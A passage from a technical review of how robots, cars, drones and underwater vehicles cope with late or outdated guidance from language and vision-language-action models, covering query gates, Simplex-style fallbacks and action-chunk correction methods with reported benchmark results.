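The program also turns the change into an acceleration by dividing it by 0.5 s. A change of +0.5 m/s becomes 1 m/s², which adds the intended 0.5 m/s if the car holds it for one 0.5 s cycle (ignoring the program's limit on how quickly acceleration may change). If the next answer took 2 s and the program held the acceleration for all of that time, the car would gain up to 2 m/s. Recalculating the desired speed correctly would not prevent this, because the program would still be applying the old acceleration.

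Qi and Guan give no rule for late or old answers, and they did not need one for their experiment. A run of 300 simulated seconds took an estimated 10 to 15 hours, so the simulation evidently paused while the models produced their answers. The stop-and-go waves they report are therefore not evidence about stale decisions.

CoMAL's stored target speed and spacing are safer to reuse than the ring-road pipeline's speed changes. According to Qi and Guan, CoMAL's LLM updates these settings about once a second, and a formula uses them to compute a new acceleration every 0.1 s. If an update is late, the formula can keep using the old settings without applying any change twice, and it still reacts to the car ahead. In the ring-road pipeline, the same formula can override the LLM's speed change only when the gap is below 2.5 m and shrinking. Qi and Guan leave a direct comparison of the two designs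 to future work, and neither study tested deliberately delayed answers.

### Storing only the direction of a change

A model can avoid outdated numbers by giving only a direction. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) applies this to a design for mobile networks at the telecoms company Ericsson. An operator sets a requirement, such as a minimum data rate for each user. When the network keeps missing it, a small language model is allowed to answer only "increase", "decrease" or "no change", with a reason. A conventional program decides the size of the step.

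In their example, the required minimum is 7.00 megabits per second (Mbps), the recent average is 6.92 Mbps, and the network has missed the requirement in 60% of the measurements. The model answers "decrease", and the program lowers the requirement to 6.92 Mbps. For a decrease, it calculates

step = gain × max(0, requirement − recent average − tolerance)

This formula can also cancel outdated advice, as long as the program uses the newest average. If the average has recovered to 7.20 Mbps before the program acts, the expression inside the brackets is negative and the step is zero. With a stored instruction to lower the requirement by 0.08 Mbps, the program would still have lowered it.

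To guard against repeated changes, the program also caps each step, keeps the requirement between a floor and a ceiling, waits a set time between changes, and allows only a fixed number of changes per alert. It logs the old value, the new value and the reason, so an engineer can see whether a change has already taken effect. The limits are mainly meant to stop the network from over-adjusting, and Demirel and colleagues did not test how well they protect against old advice.

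A drawback of this approach is that a direction leaves out how urgent the change is. In a car, "slower" could mean easing off or braking hard, and the program would have to use its own sensors to determine which.

### When the intent itself no longer fits

If a stored intent no longer suits the situation, recomputing how to carry it out does not fix the problem. Suppose the model outputs a decision to overtake while the left lane is empty, but the lane fills before the car moves over. A planner given only the instruction to change left will compute an up-to-date path into an occupied lane.

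Sometimes the recomputed number shows that the stored intent no longer fits the situation. If the car is doing 25 m/s and would end up 8 m behind another car at the same speed, the IDM with the earlier settings gives a braking rate of about 63 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve. The controller should treat such a result as a reason to drop the intent. Capping the figure at the car's maximum braking and carrying on would hide the warning. The formula also accounts only for the car in front, so it would miss a fast car coming up from behind in the new lane.

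In other cases, the numbers look normal even though the decision is stale. A stored target speed of 30 m/s produces smooth acceleration on an empty road even after the car has entered roadworks with a limit of 15 m/s. A lane change for an exit that the car has already passed can be safe but pointless. An abort condition on the gap or the time to collision would not detect either fault, so the system has to check the assumptions that failed, which are the speed limit and the route.

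Ang and colleagues also count stored guidance as good enough if new guidance would change the car's movement only negligibly. This is more practical than comparing the guidance itself, since differently worded advice can lead to the same driving. But the car would need the new guidance to make the comparison, so the test is better suited to analysing recorded drives than to deciding on the road whether to keep an intent.

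## When should the model be asked again, and what should act in the meantime?

When a stored intent no longer fits the situation, the system needs a new answer from the model. It can ask at fixed intervals, when something in the scene triggers a request, or when a small trained program, called a gate, decides to. The answer takes time in all three cases, so something else has to control the machine until it arrives.

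Asking the model at a fixed interval is the easiest approach to build, and engineers know in advance how much computing it will need. But the model can't respond to a change that happens just after one observation until the next one. On a quiet road, most requests return the same advice as before.

A trigger sends a request when a measurement crosses a threshold. It can react sooner than a fixed interval, but it misses any change that it does not measure. Ma and colleagues' car therefore uses both, querying the model when the danger rises and otherwise after 10 s.

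Many driving systems query the LLM when the scene is difficult. Ang and colleagues argue that difficulty is the wrong trigger because an LLM doesn't necessarily help in a difficult scene. They point to VLMPlanner, a similar system whose designers tried several ways of judging difficulty. None achieved a higher driving score than querying the model at every frame, although one scored only slightly lower with much less computation.

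### How ASSCG decides

ASSCG is a learned gate. At every frame, or ten times per simulated second, it chooses one of three actions for the AsyncDriver planner:

- Query: ask the LLM and replace the stored guidance.
- Cache: keep using the stored guidance.
- Drop: ignore the stored guidance, so that the fast planner drives on its own.

The first frame always triggers a query, since there is no stored guidance to reuse yet. After that, the gate bases its choice on a compact summary of the road and traffic, a score for how closely this summary matches the stored guidance, and the time since the last query. A small network with a running memory of the drive turns these inputs into an action in about 0.02 s.

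Ang and colleagues trained only the gate and left the rest of AsyncDriver unchanged. They first ran 60 scenes from each of 14 scenario types, testing every scene under eight schedules that queried the LLM every 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 frames, or never. The gate then learned to imitate the schedule that had scored best in each scene. These training examples were crude because a fixed schedule does not adjust to what happens during a drive.

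The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The gate earned rewards for safe, comfortable and lawful driving and for progress along the route, and paid a small penalty for each query. Imitation alone gave a score of 66.21 out of 100, and the second stage raised it to 67.28. The size of the penalty controls how often the gate asks:

| Penalty per query | Average frames between queries | Score |
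|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.91 | 67.25 |
| 0.0010 | 5.26 | 67.28 |
| 0.0015 | 5.69 | 66.90 |
| 0.0020 | 8.28 | 65.61 |

Asking almost three times as often as the chosen setting brought no benefit, while asking much less often cost more than a point.

### The best fixed interval varies with the situation

Ang and colleagues also ran the eight schedules on the difficult test scenes of nuPlan, a benchmark for driving planners, and looked for the best schedule in each scenario type.

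| Best schedule | Scenario types |
|---|---|
| Every frame | behind a long vehicle; starting a right turn |
| Every 3 frames | high speed |
| Every 5 frames | following another car; near several vehicles |
| Every 10 frames | changing lane; low speed; starting a left turn; stationary in traffic; stopping behind another car; passing a pick-up or drop-off area |
| Every 20 frames | waiting for a pedestrian |
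| Every 50 frames | starting straight ahead at traffic lights |
| Never | high sideways acceleration |

The last row is weak evidence against using an LLM. Never asking the LLM scored 63.02 in that row, and asking at every frame scored 62.89. It's also unclear how the "never" setting relates to GameFormer, the planner without an LLM. Ang and colleagues elsewhere equate GameFormer with dropping all guidance, but it scored only 49.03 in the same type, though it beat the best schedule in four others.

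The best schedule for each of the 14 types scores about 66.6 on average, compared with 65.00 for asking at every frame. Choosing a sensible interval for each kind of situation might therefore achieve much of ASSCG's gain without a learned gate. The 66.6 is somewhat inflated, though, because it comes from choosing the best schedules after seeing the test results.

### What the gate gained

| Policy on nuPlan's difficult scenes | Score | Computing time per frame |
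|---|---|---|
| Query at every frame | 65.00 | 0.80 s |
| Query at every fifth frame | 64.27 | 0.32 s |
| ASSCG | 67.28 | 0.32 s |
| Random actions in ASSCG's proportions | 62.79 | not reported |

ASSCG scored 2.28 points more than querying the LLM at every frame and took 60% less time. It queried at about 19% of frames, nearly the same rate as the five-frame schedule, so its 3-point lead over that schedule comes from choosing better moments and from dropping some guidance. The random policy's result confirms that the mix of actions alone is not enough. Most of the gain came from three scenario types: pick-up and drop-off areas (10.5 points), starts at traffic lights (8.1) and lane changes (4.8). On a larger set of nuPlan scenes, ASSCG scored 77.78, against 75.41 for querying at every frame.

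These results are less informative about late answers. A query takes about 0.8 s on the hardware used, or eight frames of simulated traffic. When Ang and colleagues delayed every answer by three frames, the score fell to 66.76, but they did not report a test with an eight-frame delay. Even the average time per frame, 0.32 s, is more than three times the 0.1 s that a frame represents.

They also tested a simpler gate on NAVSIM, a benchmark that requires one path for the next 4 s in each scene. There is no stored guidance to reuse, so the gate only chooses between a fast planner and a slower one that contains a vision-language model. It chose the slower one in about 40% of scenes and scored 91.4, compared with 90.8 for a system that always used the slower one. The average response time fell from about 350 to 270 ms. This supports asking the model selectively, but it cannot show when stored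 guidance needs replacing.

### When fresh guidance makes driving worse

Ang and colleagues define a failure interval as a period in which consulting the LLM leads to worse driving than not consulting it:

driving score with the call − driving score without it < −threshold

The LLM may misjudge a distance, wrongly infer that something is behind an obstruction, or misread a local traffic rule. The straight-road example in the first section included an interval of such failures. Asking more often makes the guidance more recent, but it doesn't help during such an interval because the new guidance is bad too.

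The Drop action is meant for these periods. ASSCG used it in 12% of frames and at least once in 45% of drives. In one drive it dropped the guidance around frame 60, and the car slowed and avoided a collision. Without Drop, the score fell from 67.28 to 66.71 at nearly the same query rate, so Drop accounts for about a quarter of the gain.

More frequent calls still help on average. Among the fixed schedules, calling the model at every frame scored 0.73 points higher than calling it at every fifth frame. The exceptions are hard to recognise because they are defined by comparing two versions of the same drive, and a car on the road gets only one. ASSCG has to infer from training that a scene resembles those in which guidance did harm. Fairly frequent mistakes are tolerable because the fast planner drives reasonably well by itself.

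### Calling for help when a drone is stuck

A drone that flies well on its own until it reaches a dead end has a stronger reason to consult a model selectively. In *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared five policies for consulting a remote LLM. The LLM may only choose from a list of recovery manoeuvres, such as returning to the goal direction or holding position, and software on the drone's side checks the choice before carrying it out.

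The drone flew 80 simulated missions under each policy, half in ordinary conditions and half in hard or ambiguous ones. A mission succeeded if the drone finished within 1 m of its goal without a collision, an altitude violation or a failure of the remote service.

| Policy | Successes, ordinary (of 40) | Successes, hard (of 40) | Calls per mission, ordinary / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 35 | 2 | 0 / 0 |
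| Ask once | 39 | 30 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Ask periodically | 34 | 25 | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| Ask when rules trigger | 37 | 39 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Learned gate | 40 | 38 | 0.15 / 1.0 |

Under one rule, the drone requested help after 5 s without progress and treated the request as urgent after 10 s. In the hard missions, the learned gate made as many calls as the ask-once policy but succeeded eight more times, which suggests that the timing of the call matters a good deal.

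The results probably understate how well the periodic policy performed. A mission counted as unsuccessful if the remote service failed at any point, even if the drone reached its goal, and a policy that calls the service three times has three chances of such a failure. Service failures could account for all six of the periodic policy's unsuccessful ordinary missions and up to nine of its 15 unsuccessful hard ones.

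The learned gate's advantage was in the ordinary missions, where it rarely called the model. It did not clearly beat the rules in the hard missions, where they differed by one success. The gate uses 18 measurements, including recent progress, obstacle risk and the remaining call budget, to estimate whether a call would improve progress over the next five steps enough to justify making it. A separate fixed rule also permits a call when the drone is blocked and making no progress. In the hard missions, the estimate and the fixed rule together produced 38 successes, compared with 25 for the estimate alone and 16 for the fixed rule alone.

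The gate is also sensitive to small changes in its threshold. At the chosen value of 0.997, the estimate was high enough to prompt a call in 18 of 30 hard test episodes, but at 0.998 it would not have prompted a call in any of them.

A typical answer took about 4 s. A drone stuck at a dead end can usually wait that long, because the obstacle will still be there. In traffic, the same wait could make the advice useless, so this study's good results with event-triggered calls do not apply directly to cars.

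### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The fallback controls the system while it waits for an answer or after it has rejected one. Control engineers have long used a design called Simplex for this. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to prove correct, but a slow one has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program with a timer, prevents it from adding or changing items, and checks that the output is in order. If the output is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

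A car's controller can't check a steering command so directly, because there is no simple test for the right one. Simplex instead checks whether a simple controller could still recover after the command. Engineers work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the machine back to safety. A monitor lets the complex controller act while the machine stays inside that set, and switches to the simple one before the machine leaves it. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the limits that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, can handle.

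The monitor protects against stale commands without measuring their age. It allows a command only if the command leaves enough room to recover, so it also limits the harm from new but mistaken guidance.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to neural networks, whose response times vary. Its monitor can also switch to the backup when an output misses its deadline. The backup and the monitor run in a separate, protected part of the same computer, so a crash or delay in the neural network's software does not stop them.

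*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as a safeguard for machines that use LLMs and similar large models. *ADMITBench* (2026) borrows Simplex's separation of roles to test LLM advice for industrial plants. The LLM proposes an action, and an independent program decides whether it is admissible. The test does not control a plant.

### Black-box Simplex: a safe plan in store

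Proving that even a simple backup is safe can be hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check during operation. At each control step, the system does the following:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with this command and ends safely.
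3. A checking program simulates the plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the system stores it and carries out its first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the plan already in store.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 35 m away, can brake at 5 m/s² and has control steps of 1 s. At each step, the complex controller proposes holding the speed and the backup adds full braking afterwards, so each plan needs 10 m for the next step and 10 m to stop.

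| Distance to the obstacle | Distance the new plan needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 20 m | plan accepted and stored |
| 25 m | 20 m | plan accepted and stored |
| 15 m | 20 m | plan rejected; the car brakes under the stored plan |

The car stops 5 m before the obstacle, even though the complex controller never proposed braking.

A plan counts as safe only if it stays safe when the system repeats its last command forever. For the car, that command is to stay stopped with the brakes on. As long as the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, it always has one stored. This proof holds whatever the two controllers propose, but it depends on an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings. If that model omits pedestrians who could step into the road, the stored plan can become stale like any other decision.

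The margins can also be small. In a simulation of 15 aircraft crossing a circle, the closest pair came within 1,500.5 ft of each other, and the required separation was 1,500 ft. Each aircraft started at 807 ft/s, so a position 0.1 s old would be off by about 80 ft. The checking program would have to allow for that delay explicitly.

### Why holding the last command is not neutral

A machine that does nothing, or holds its last command, may simply prolong the decision that has just expired.

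Holding the last steering angle can go wrong within seconds. A car taking a bend of 400 m radius at 20 m/s accelerates sideways at 20² ÷ 400 = 1 m/s². If the road straightens and the car holds the same steering angle for 2 s, it moves about ½ × 1 × 2² = 2 m sideways, enough to cross into the next lane. Holding the last target position in the lane would have been fine, because the controller would have recomputed the steering angle as the road straightened.

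A useful test, from Mehmood and colleagues, is whether the fallback would remain safe if no new answer ever came. Keeping the current speed behind another car fails this test. A drone hovering in clear air passes, at least until its battery runs low. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so the initial safe plan in the aircraft simulation was for each aircraft to fly in a circle that did not cross the others.

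### An underwater vehicle that holds its heading

*LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small submarine that requests a new route from an LLM when it strays from its course or a rudder fails. A program checks that the route stays within the permitted water, the speed is within limits and the vehicle can make the turns. If a check fails, the LLM tries again with a note of what was wrong. Once the LLM has used up its attempts, the vehicle holds its last valid heading and slows to its minimum speed.

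Slowing down is sensible, because the vehicle covers less distance on outdated information. Holding the heading is more doubtful, because a heading that is right in still water can be wrong in a current. In one of the simulations, a current pushed the vehicle sideways at 0.3 m/s, and it was 10 m off course after about 34 s.

Slowing down can make a correct heading stale. A vehicle moving through the water at 2 m/s can cancel a 0.3 m/s cross-current by pointing about 9° into it. If the fallback halves the speed and keeps the heading, the vehicle cancels only half of the current and drifts at 0.15 m/s, or 10 m in just over a minute. The fallback therefore has to recompute the heading for the new speed, or at least have its own time limit, after which the vehicle surfaces or stops.

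None of the reported trials used this fallback. In the lake, with the lower rudder removed, the LLM's first new route passed every check. It widened the turns from 4 to 12 m and cut the speed from 2 knots to 1, and the vehicle completed its mission. The published rule also includes no command for the time between a failed check and the last attempt, when the vehicle presumably continues on its old route. The software that would have ordered the fallback ran on shore for convenience and communicated with the vehicle over a wireless link. If the link had failed, the fallback order could not have reached the vehicle, so real missions need that software on board.

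### The price of falling back too often

A system that never uses the model avoids every stale decision, but it may also get less done. Mehmood and colleagues note that in their design, a checking program that rejected every new plan would be perfectly safe but would accomplish nothing. The drone that never asked for help succeeded in only 2 of 40 hard missions. Rejecting every approval also lowered the average reward in Shraga and colleagues' sensor network, and Qiu and Schotten's car drove more slowly at long horizons.

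Careful checking can prevent collisions with little disruption. In a simulation with four aircraft, an existing collision-avoidance system kept them at least 5,342 ft apart. Black-box Simplex let them come within 1,600 ft, still above the required 1,500 ft, so their detours were much smaller. In another test, 12 robots rejected new plans ten times while crossing a circle, and all still reached their goals without a collision.

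In ordinary Simplex, the monitor takes over needlessly in any state from which the backup could recover but engineers haven't proved that it can. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by computing the safe set for the current context during operation and choosing among several backup controllers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary handovers.

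Switching back too soon can lead to repeated switching, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. The usual remedy is to set different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. A car might switch to its fallback when the time to collision falls below 3 s and switch back only when it exceeds 5 s, so that a reading that fluctuates around 3 s does not cause constant switching.

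The car should send the model a new request as soon as the fallback takes over, rather than resume the old advisory when the fallback ends. By then the advisory is even older, and the fallback has changed the car's speed and position. The request should include the fact that the car is slowing down, so that the answer fits the situation the fallback is creating.

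## Can a fast controller cope with guidance that is already old?

Engineers can also design a fast controller to work with old guidance instead of rejecting it. Most research on this concerns robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs). These models take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements instead of text. A VLA often answers within tens to hundreds of milliseconds, much faster than the language models in earlier sections. But a robot arm may need a new command every 20 ms, so the model is too slow to compute each one separately.

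### Action chunks

A VLA therefore outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands produced in one call. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, can produce 50 commands at a time for a robot that uses 50 per second. The robot carries out only some of them, for example the first 25, before switching to a newer chunk.

The simplest robots stop and wait while the model computes the next chunk. The pauses slow the work and make the robot move differently from the demonstrations the model learned from. To avoid them, the robot can start the next call early and keep following the old chunk until the new one is ready. (Control engineers send buffers of future commands over unreliable networks for a similar reason.)

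Researchers measure the wait in control steps:

inference delay = computing and network time / length of a control step, rounded down

At 50 Hz, a control step lasts 20 ms. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) estimates a wait of 273 ms, or 13 steps, for a model that runs in a slow cloud service and is reached over a 4G connection. It estimates a delay of two steps for the same model on a computer built into the robot. Rounding 13.65 steps down to 13 is slightly optimistic, since a robot that can switch only at the start of a step would have to wait for the 14th. Some studies round up, so their delays can differ by a step for the same computing time.

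When a new chunk arrives after 13 steps, its first 13 commands are for moments that have passed, so the robot skips them. The rest may not continue smoothly from the robot's current motion. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes an arm whose old chunk takes it over an obstacle and whose new chunk takes it under. Either path would work, but switching halfway requires a violent jump. Averaging the two makes the jump smaller but can send the arm towards the obstacle.

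Even without a jump, the new chunk is based on an old observation, and the robot does not correct the chunk while carrying it out. In *Leave No Observation Behind*, Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) calculate that if the delay is *d* steps and the robot carries out *e* commands from each chunk, every command is based on an observation between *d* and *d* + *e* steps old. With a delay of 6 steps and 25 commands per chunk at 50 Hz, that is between 0.12 and 0.62 s.

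### Fitting the new chunk to the old one

Black and colleagues' remedy, real-time chunking, prevents the jumps. While the model computes a new chunk, the robot carries out a few more, already known commands from the old one. The method starts the new chunk with those commands and has the model fill in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

It works as follows:

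1. The system starts a call before the old chunk runs out. It assumes that the delay will be as long as the longest recent one.
2. It fixes the commands that the robot will carry out during that delay.
3. The model generates the new chunk by gradually turning random numbers into commands. At each stage, the method pulls the result towards the old chunk, strongly at the start and more weakly later on.
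4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it and skips the commands it has already carried out.

For a chunk of 16 commands, a delay of four steps and five commands carried out between calls, the method's formula gives these weights:

| Commands in the new chunk | Overlap with the old chunk | Pull towards the old chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | the robot carries these out while it waits | 1 |
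| 5–11 | the old chunk also covers this period | falls from 0.71 to 0.01 |
| 12–16 | the old chunk has ended | 0 |

The gradual decrease matters because fixing only the first four commands would leave the model free to change its plan abruptly at the fifth.

Black and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. They ran 480 trials and added up to 200 ms of delay. Real-time chunking completed the tasks at the same rate with or without the delay, while a robot that paused between chunks slowed steadily as the delay grew. With 100 ms or more added, the methods that averaged chunks shook the robot enough to trigger its protective stop.

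These tests are strong evidence that the method keeps the movement smooth, but weaker evidence of how well it handles old information, because cables and shirts mostly stay where they are while the model computes. The method doesn't give the model newer observations, and its extra computation raised the model's response time from 76 to 97 ms, which made each observation slightly older.

### Training the model for the delay

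Agouzoul describes a later version of real-time chunking that avoids the extra computation by training the model to continue a chunk that has already begun. In training, the model receives the first few commands of a recorded demonstration and predicts the rest. The number of commands varies at random to imitate different delays. On the robot, the model receives the commands already committed instead of recorded ones. In Agouzoul's timing test, this version took 403 ms per chunk, about the same as the unmodified model (405 ms), while the original real-time chunking took 470 ms.

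Another method gives the model a better starting point. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, point out that the robot's own position at the end of the delay is largely predictable, because the system knows which commands the robot will carry out until then. If each command is a small movement, then

predicted position = current position + sum of the commands still to be carried out

Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from the edge of a table and moves 1 cm farther away each step. With a delay of three steps, VLASH gives the model the latest image but a position of 13 cm, so the model plans from where the gripper will be when the new chunk starts.

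Changing this input is not enough, because current VLAs rely much more on the images than on the stated position. Tang and colleagues therefore train the model on images from one moment of a recording, paired with the position and correct commands from a few steps later. The same image then appears with several different correct commands, so the model has to use the position to choose between them.

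VLASH does not explicitly predict how the surroundings will change. The model may still learn to anticipate regular motion, such as the flight of a ball, because the recorded commands were responses to what happened a few steps after the image. It cannot anticipate a change that the image gives no sign of, such as someone picking up the object.

In a table tennis test, a robot using VLASH returned 11 of 20 serves. It returned none with real-time chunking, with uncorrected chunks, or with pauses between chunks. In a game of hitting targets as they lit up, VLASH averaged 28.8 hits per round, compared with 11.0 for real-time chunking. The inference delay was short, however. Tang and colleagues report a delay of two steps at 30 Hz, or less than 0.1 s, for the same laptop in their other tests.

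Tang and colleagues also report that VLASH reacts to changes up to 11.8 times faster than a robot that pauses between chunks. Most of this gain comes from calling the model continuously instead of every half second. Real-time chunking on the same schedule would react more than five times faster than the pausing robot.

### Correcting every command

None of these methods lets the robot respond to an observation that arrives after the call has started. Sendai and colleagues add a small network, called A2C2, that does this at every control step. It receives the newest observation, the planned command, the command's place in the chunk and, in the larger version, some of the VLA's internal results. Its output is a correction:

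executed command = planned command + correction

Sendai and colleagues train the small correcting network by running the finished VLA on recorded demonstrations and comparing its planned commands with what the demonstrator did. The network learns to predict the difference, both for commands early in a chunk and for older ones near the end. The VLA does not change. In a test with simulated robot arms, the correcting network had 32 million parameters and the VLA had 450 million.

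| Commands carried out per chunk | Delay | Success without A2C2 | Success with A2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| 50 | none | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| 40 | 10 steps | 64.4% | 84.2% |

In the first row, the robot acts on fairly recent observations, yet A2C2 still adds 7.4 points, so part of its benefit comes from improving the VLA's commands in general. The 19.8-point gain in the last row therefore overstates how much A2C2 compensates for old observations.

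### The four methods under the same conditions

The four methods used different software and base models, so their published results are hard to compare. Agouzoul rebuilt all four in the same software and tested them in two simulators. Kinetix simulates two-dimensional physics, with fast tasks such as throwing and balancing. LIBERO simulates a robot arm that moves objects on a table.

On Kinetix, with chunks of 16 commands and a delay of eight steps, the uncorrected method solved under 40% of the tasks, while A2C2 solved over 90%. With chunks of 30 commands and long delays, real-time chunking was barely better than no correction. Training VLASH for delays of up to 15 steps improved its results at delays of six steps or more but lowered them by nearly 10 points at short delays. Training with simulated delay did not have this drawback.

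The ranking was different on LIBERO, where the chunks had 50 commands. The success rates are approximate.

| Method | No delay | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training with simulated delays of up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| Training with simulated delays of up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained for up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
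| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The objects in LIBERO hardly move unless the robot moves them, so most of the uncorrected method's collapse must come from the robot's own movement, since the arm is no longer where the model assumed. VLASH is designed to remove this error, which helps explain why its performance hardly declined.

But VLASH had an unfair advantage in this test. LIBERO describes the arm by its position but controls it by its speed, so adding up the commands does not give the future position. Agouzoul instead supplied true future states from the recorded data, which a real robot would not have. The VLASH team's published code does the same, so their LIBERO results probably need the same caution. On Kinetix, a version with true future states did about as well as the ordinary one, but the two simulators are too different for this to show whether the advantage affected the LIBERO results.

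Real-time chunking's lead in the test with no delay is also suspicious, because the method had no delay to correct. The listed settings allow it to start a new chunk after 10 commands, while the main setting for the comparison was 50. If it did replan more often, that alone could explain the lead. In Sendai and colleagues' test, the uncorrected VLA scored almost 10 points higher with 10 commands per chunk than with 50.

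A2C2 performed best overall, but it did poorly in a small test on real robot arms. *Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own method on six tasks and included A2C2 for reference. A2C2 succeeded in 40% of trials, while SmolVLA, a small VLA without the correction, succeeded in 65%. This is weak evidence against A2C2, because each task had only 10 trials and the paper made no controlled comparison between the two. It is still a reason not to rely on the simulations alone.

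### Choosing between chunks at the last moment

A robot can also prepare several chunks and choose one later. In *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the VLA generates four or eight candidate chunks from the same observation. One control step before switching chunks, the system takes a new observation and selects the candidate that fits it best. The robot then follows that chunk until the next switch. This resembles revalidation, except that the system picks the best of several stored answers instead of accepting or rejecting one.

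The VLA scores the candidates. The system mixes each one with random noise, gives the model the newer observation, and has it estimate how to remove the noise. If the estimate leads back to the candidate, the candidate is close to what the model would propose now. The score therefore measures agreement with the model, so it cannot reveal a mistake that the model would repeat.

On Kinetix with a delay of four steps, PACT-VLA succeeded in 77.2% of trials, real-time chunking in 62.2% and the uncorrected method in 48.9%. The selection can also be added to other methods. It raised the success rate of VLASH, which had its own specially trained model, from 80.4% to 85.0%.

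The test on real robots isolates the value of the newer observation. The robots toasted bread, loaded a dishwasher and poured coffee beans, with 50 trials of each method on each task.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| One chunk, no correction | 60.0% |
| Four candidates, scored with the old observation | 64.7% |
| VLASH | 66.0% |
| Four candidates, scored with the newer observation | 82.0% |

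Having more candidates to choose from added less than 5 points, and the newer observation added another 17.

The gains were much smaller on LIBERO. With NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 model, success without selection fell from 93.4% at a delay of one step to 51.2% at four steps, where PACT-VLA raised it only to 56.4%. All the candidates come from the old observation, so none of them may be good. At a delay of one step, PACT-VLA did slightly worse than a single chunk, because the observation one step before the switch is the one the model started from and gives no new information for choosing.

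Generating and scoring four candidates took 60 ms on a fast graphics processor, compared with 35 ms for a single chunk. Both fit within two control steps at 30 Hz, so the extra work did not delay the switch, though it could on slower hardware.

### Fast controllers trained on old guidance

In another design, the slow part only summarizes the scene, and a small, fast part turns that summary into movement. GR00T N1, an earlier NVIDIA model for humanoid robots, has a large, slow component and a small, fast one. Black and colleagues note that such designs need their own training method and limit the size of the fast part. The fast part also has to cope with a summary that is older than the robot's current state, which it can learn to do if its training includes old summaries.

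Li and colleagues trained their driving agent this way. They left a random number of recent frames out of the large model's stored summary but always gave the small network the current camera image. The network's predicted path was off by 0.031 m on average, compared with 0.037 m for an identical network trained only with current summaries.

That comparison gave both networks up-to-date summaries, and Li and colleagues report no drives with the second network. The result shows that varied training made the network more accurate, but not how much that training helped with old guidance. The rise in route completion from 82.1% to 94.0%, described earlier, does not show this either, because the same trained network drove in both cases. Even with fresh commands, the car hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for the original LMDrive agent, which covered much less of each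 route.

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of the training directly. Their robot's slow part, taken from a VLA called UniVLA, updates its summary three to five times a second, and the fast part computes new commands at every step. In training, the fast part received summaries up to about a second old, along with the robot's last second of commands, which help it judge how far the task has progressed. The table shows success on LIBERO's long tasks.

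| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Summary and commands computed together | 92.0% |
| Old summary reused, no special training | 85.2% |
| With recent commands only | 86.4% |
| With training on old summaries only | 89.0% |
| With both | 91.2% |

Reusing old summaries cost 6.8 points, and the two additions recovered 6.0 of them. Training on old summaries did most of the work.

On the real arms, the two-speed version succeeded in 93.3% of trials, compared with 78.3% for the original UniVLA. It used older summaries but could adjust to the robot's current position at every step, while the original followed each chunk without correction. Neither version would have noticed a moved object immediately, because the fast part received no new images. Yan and colleagues warn that old summaries may still mislead the robot when the scene changes quickly, and suggest updating the summary when needed instead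 of on a fixed schedule, as ASSCG's learned gate does for a car.

### Guidance that is seconds old

Most of these delays last a fraction of a second. Even the 20 steps in Agouzoul's LIBERO test would take only 0.4 s at 50 Hz. The closest evidence on longer delays comes from *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a driving system whose slow part is a video model, not a language model. The video model updates its summary of the scene once a second. The fast part computes a new path ten times a second from that summary and the current camera images. In tests in the CARLA simulator, the summary was always between 1.0 and 1.9 s old, and the system's driving score was 80.3 out of 100.

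Wang and colleagues then delayed the commands instead:

| Delay before a command takes effect | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 0.1 s | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 0.5 s | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1 s | 11.3 | 0.9% |

The car could drive with a summary almost 2 s old but hardly at all with commands 1 s old. The current images account for part of this difference, since the driving score fell by 10.8 points without them. The system had also trained with summaries of these ages but apparently not with delayed commands, so a system trained for late commands might do better than the results in the table.

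The slow part also learned to look ahead. In training, it had to predict the next 2 s of video, a period that Wang and colleagues chose with a simple rule:

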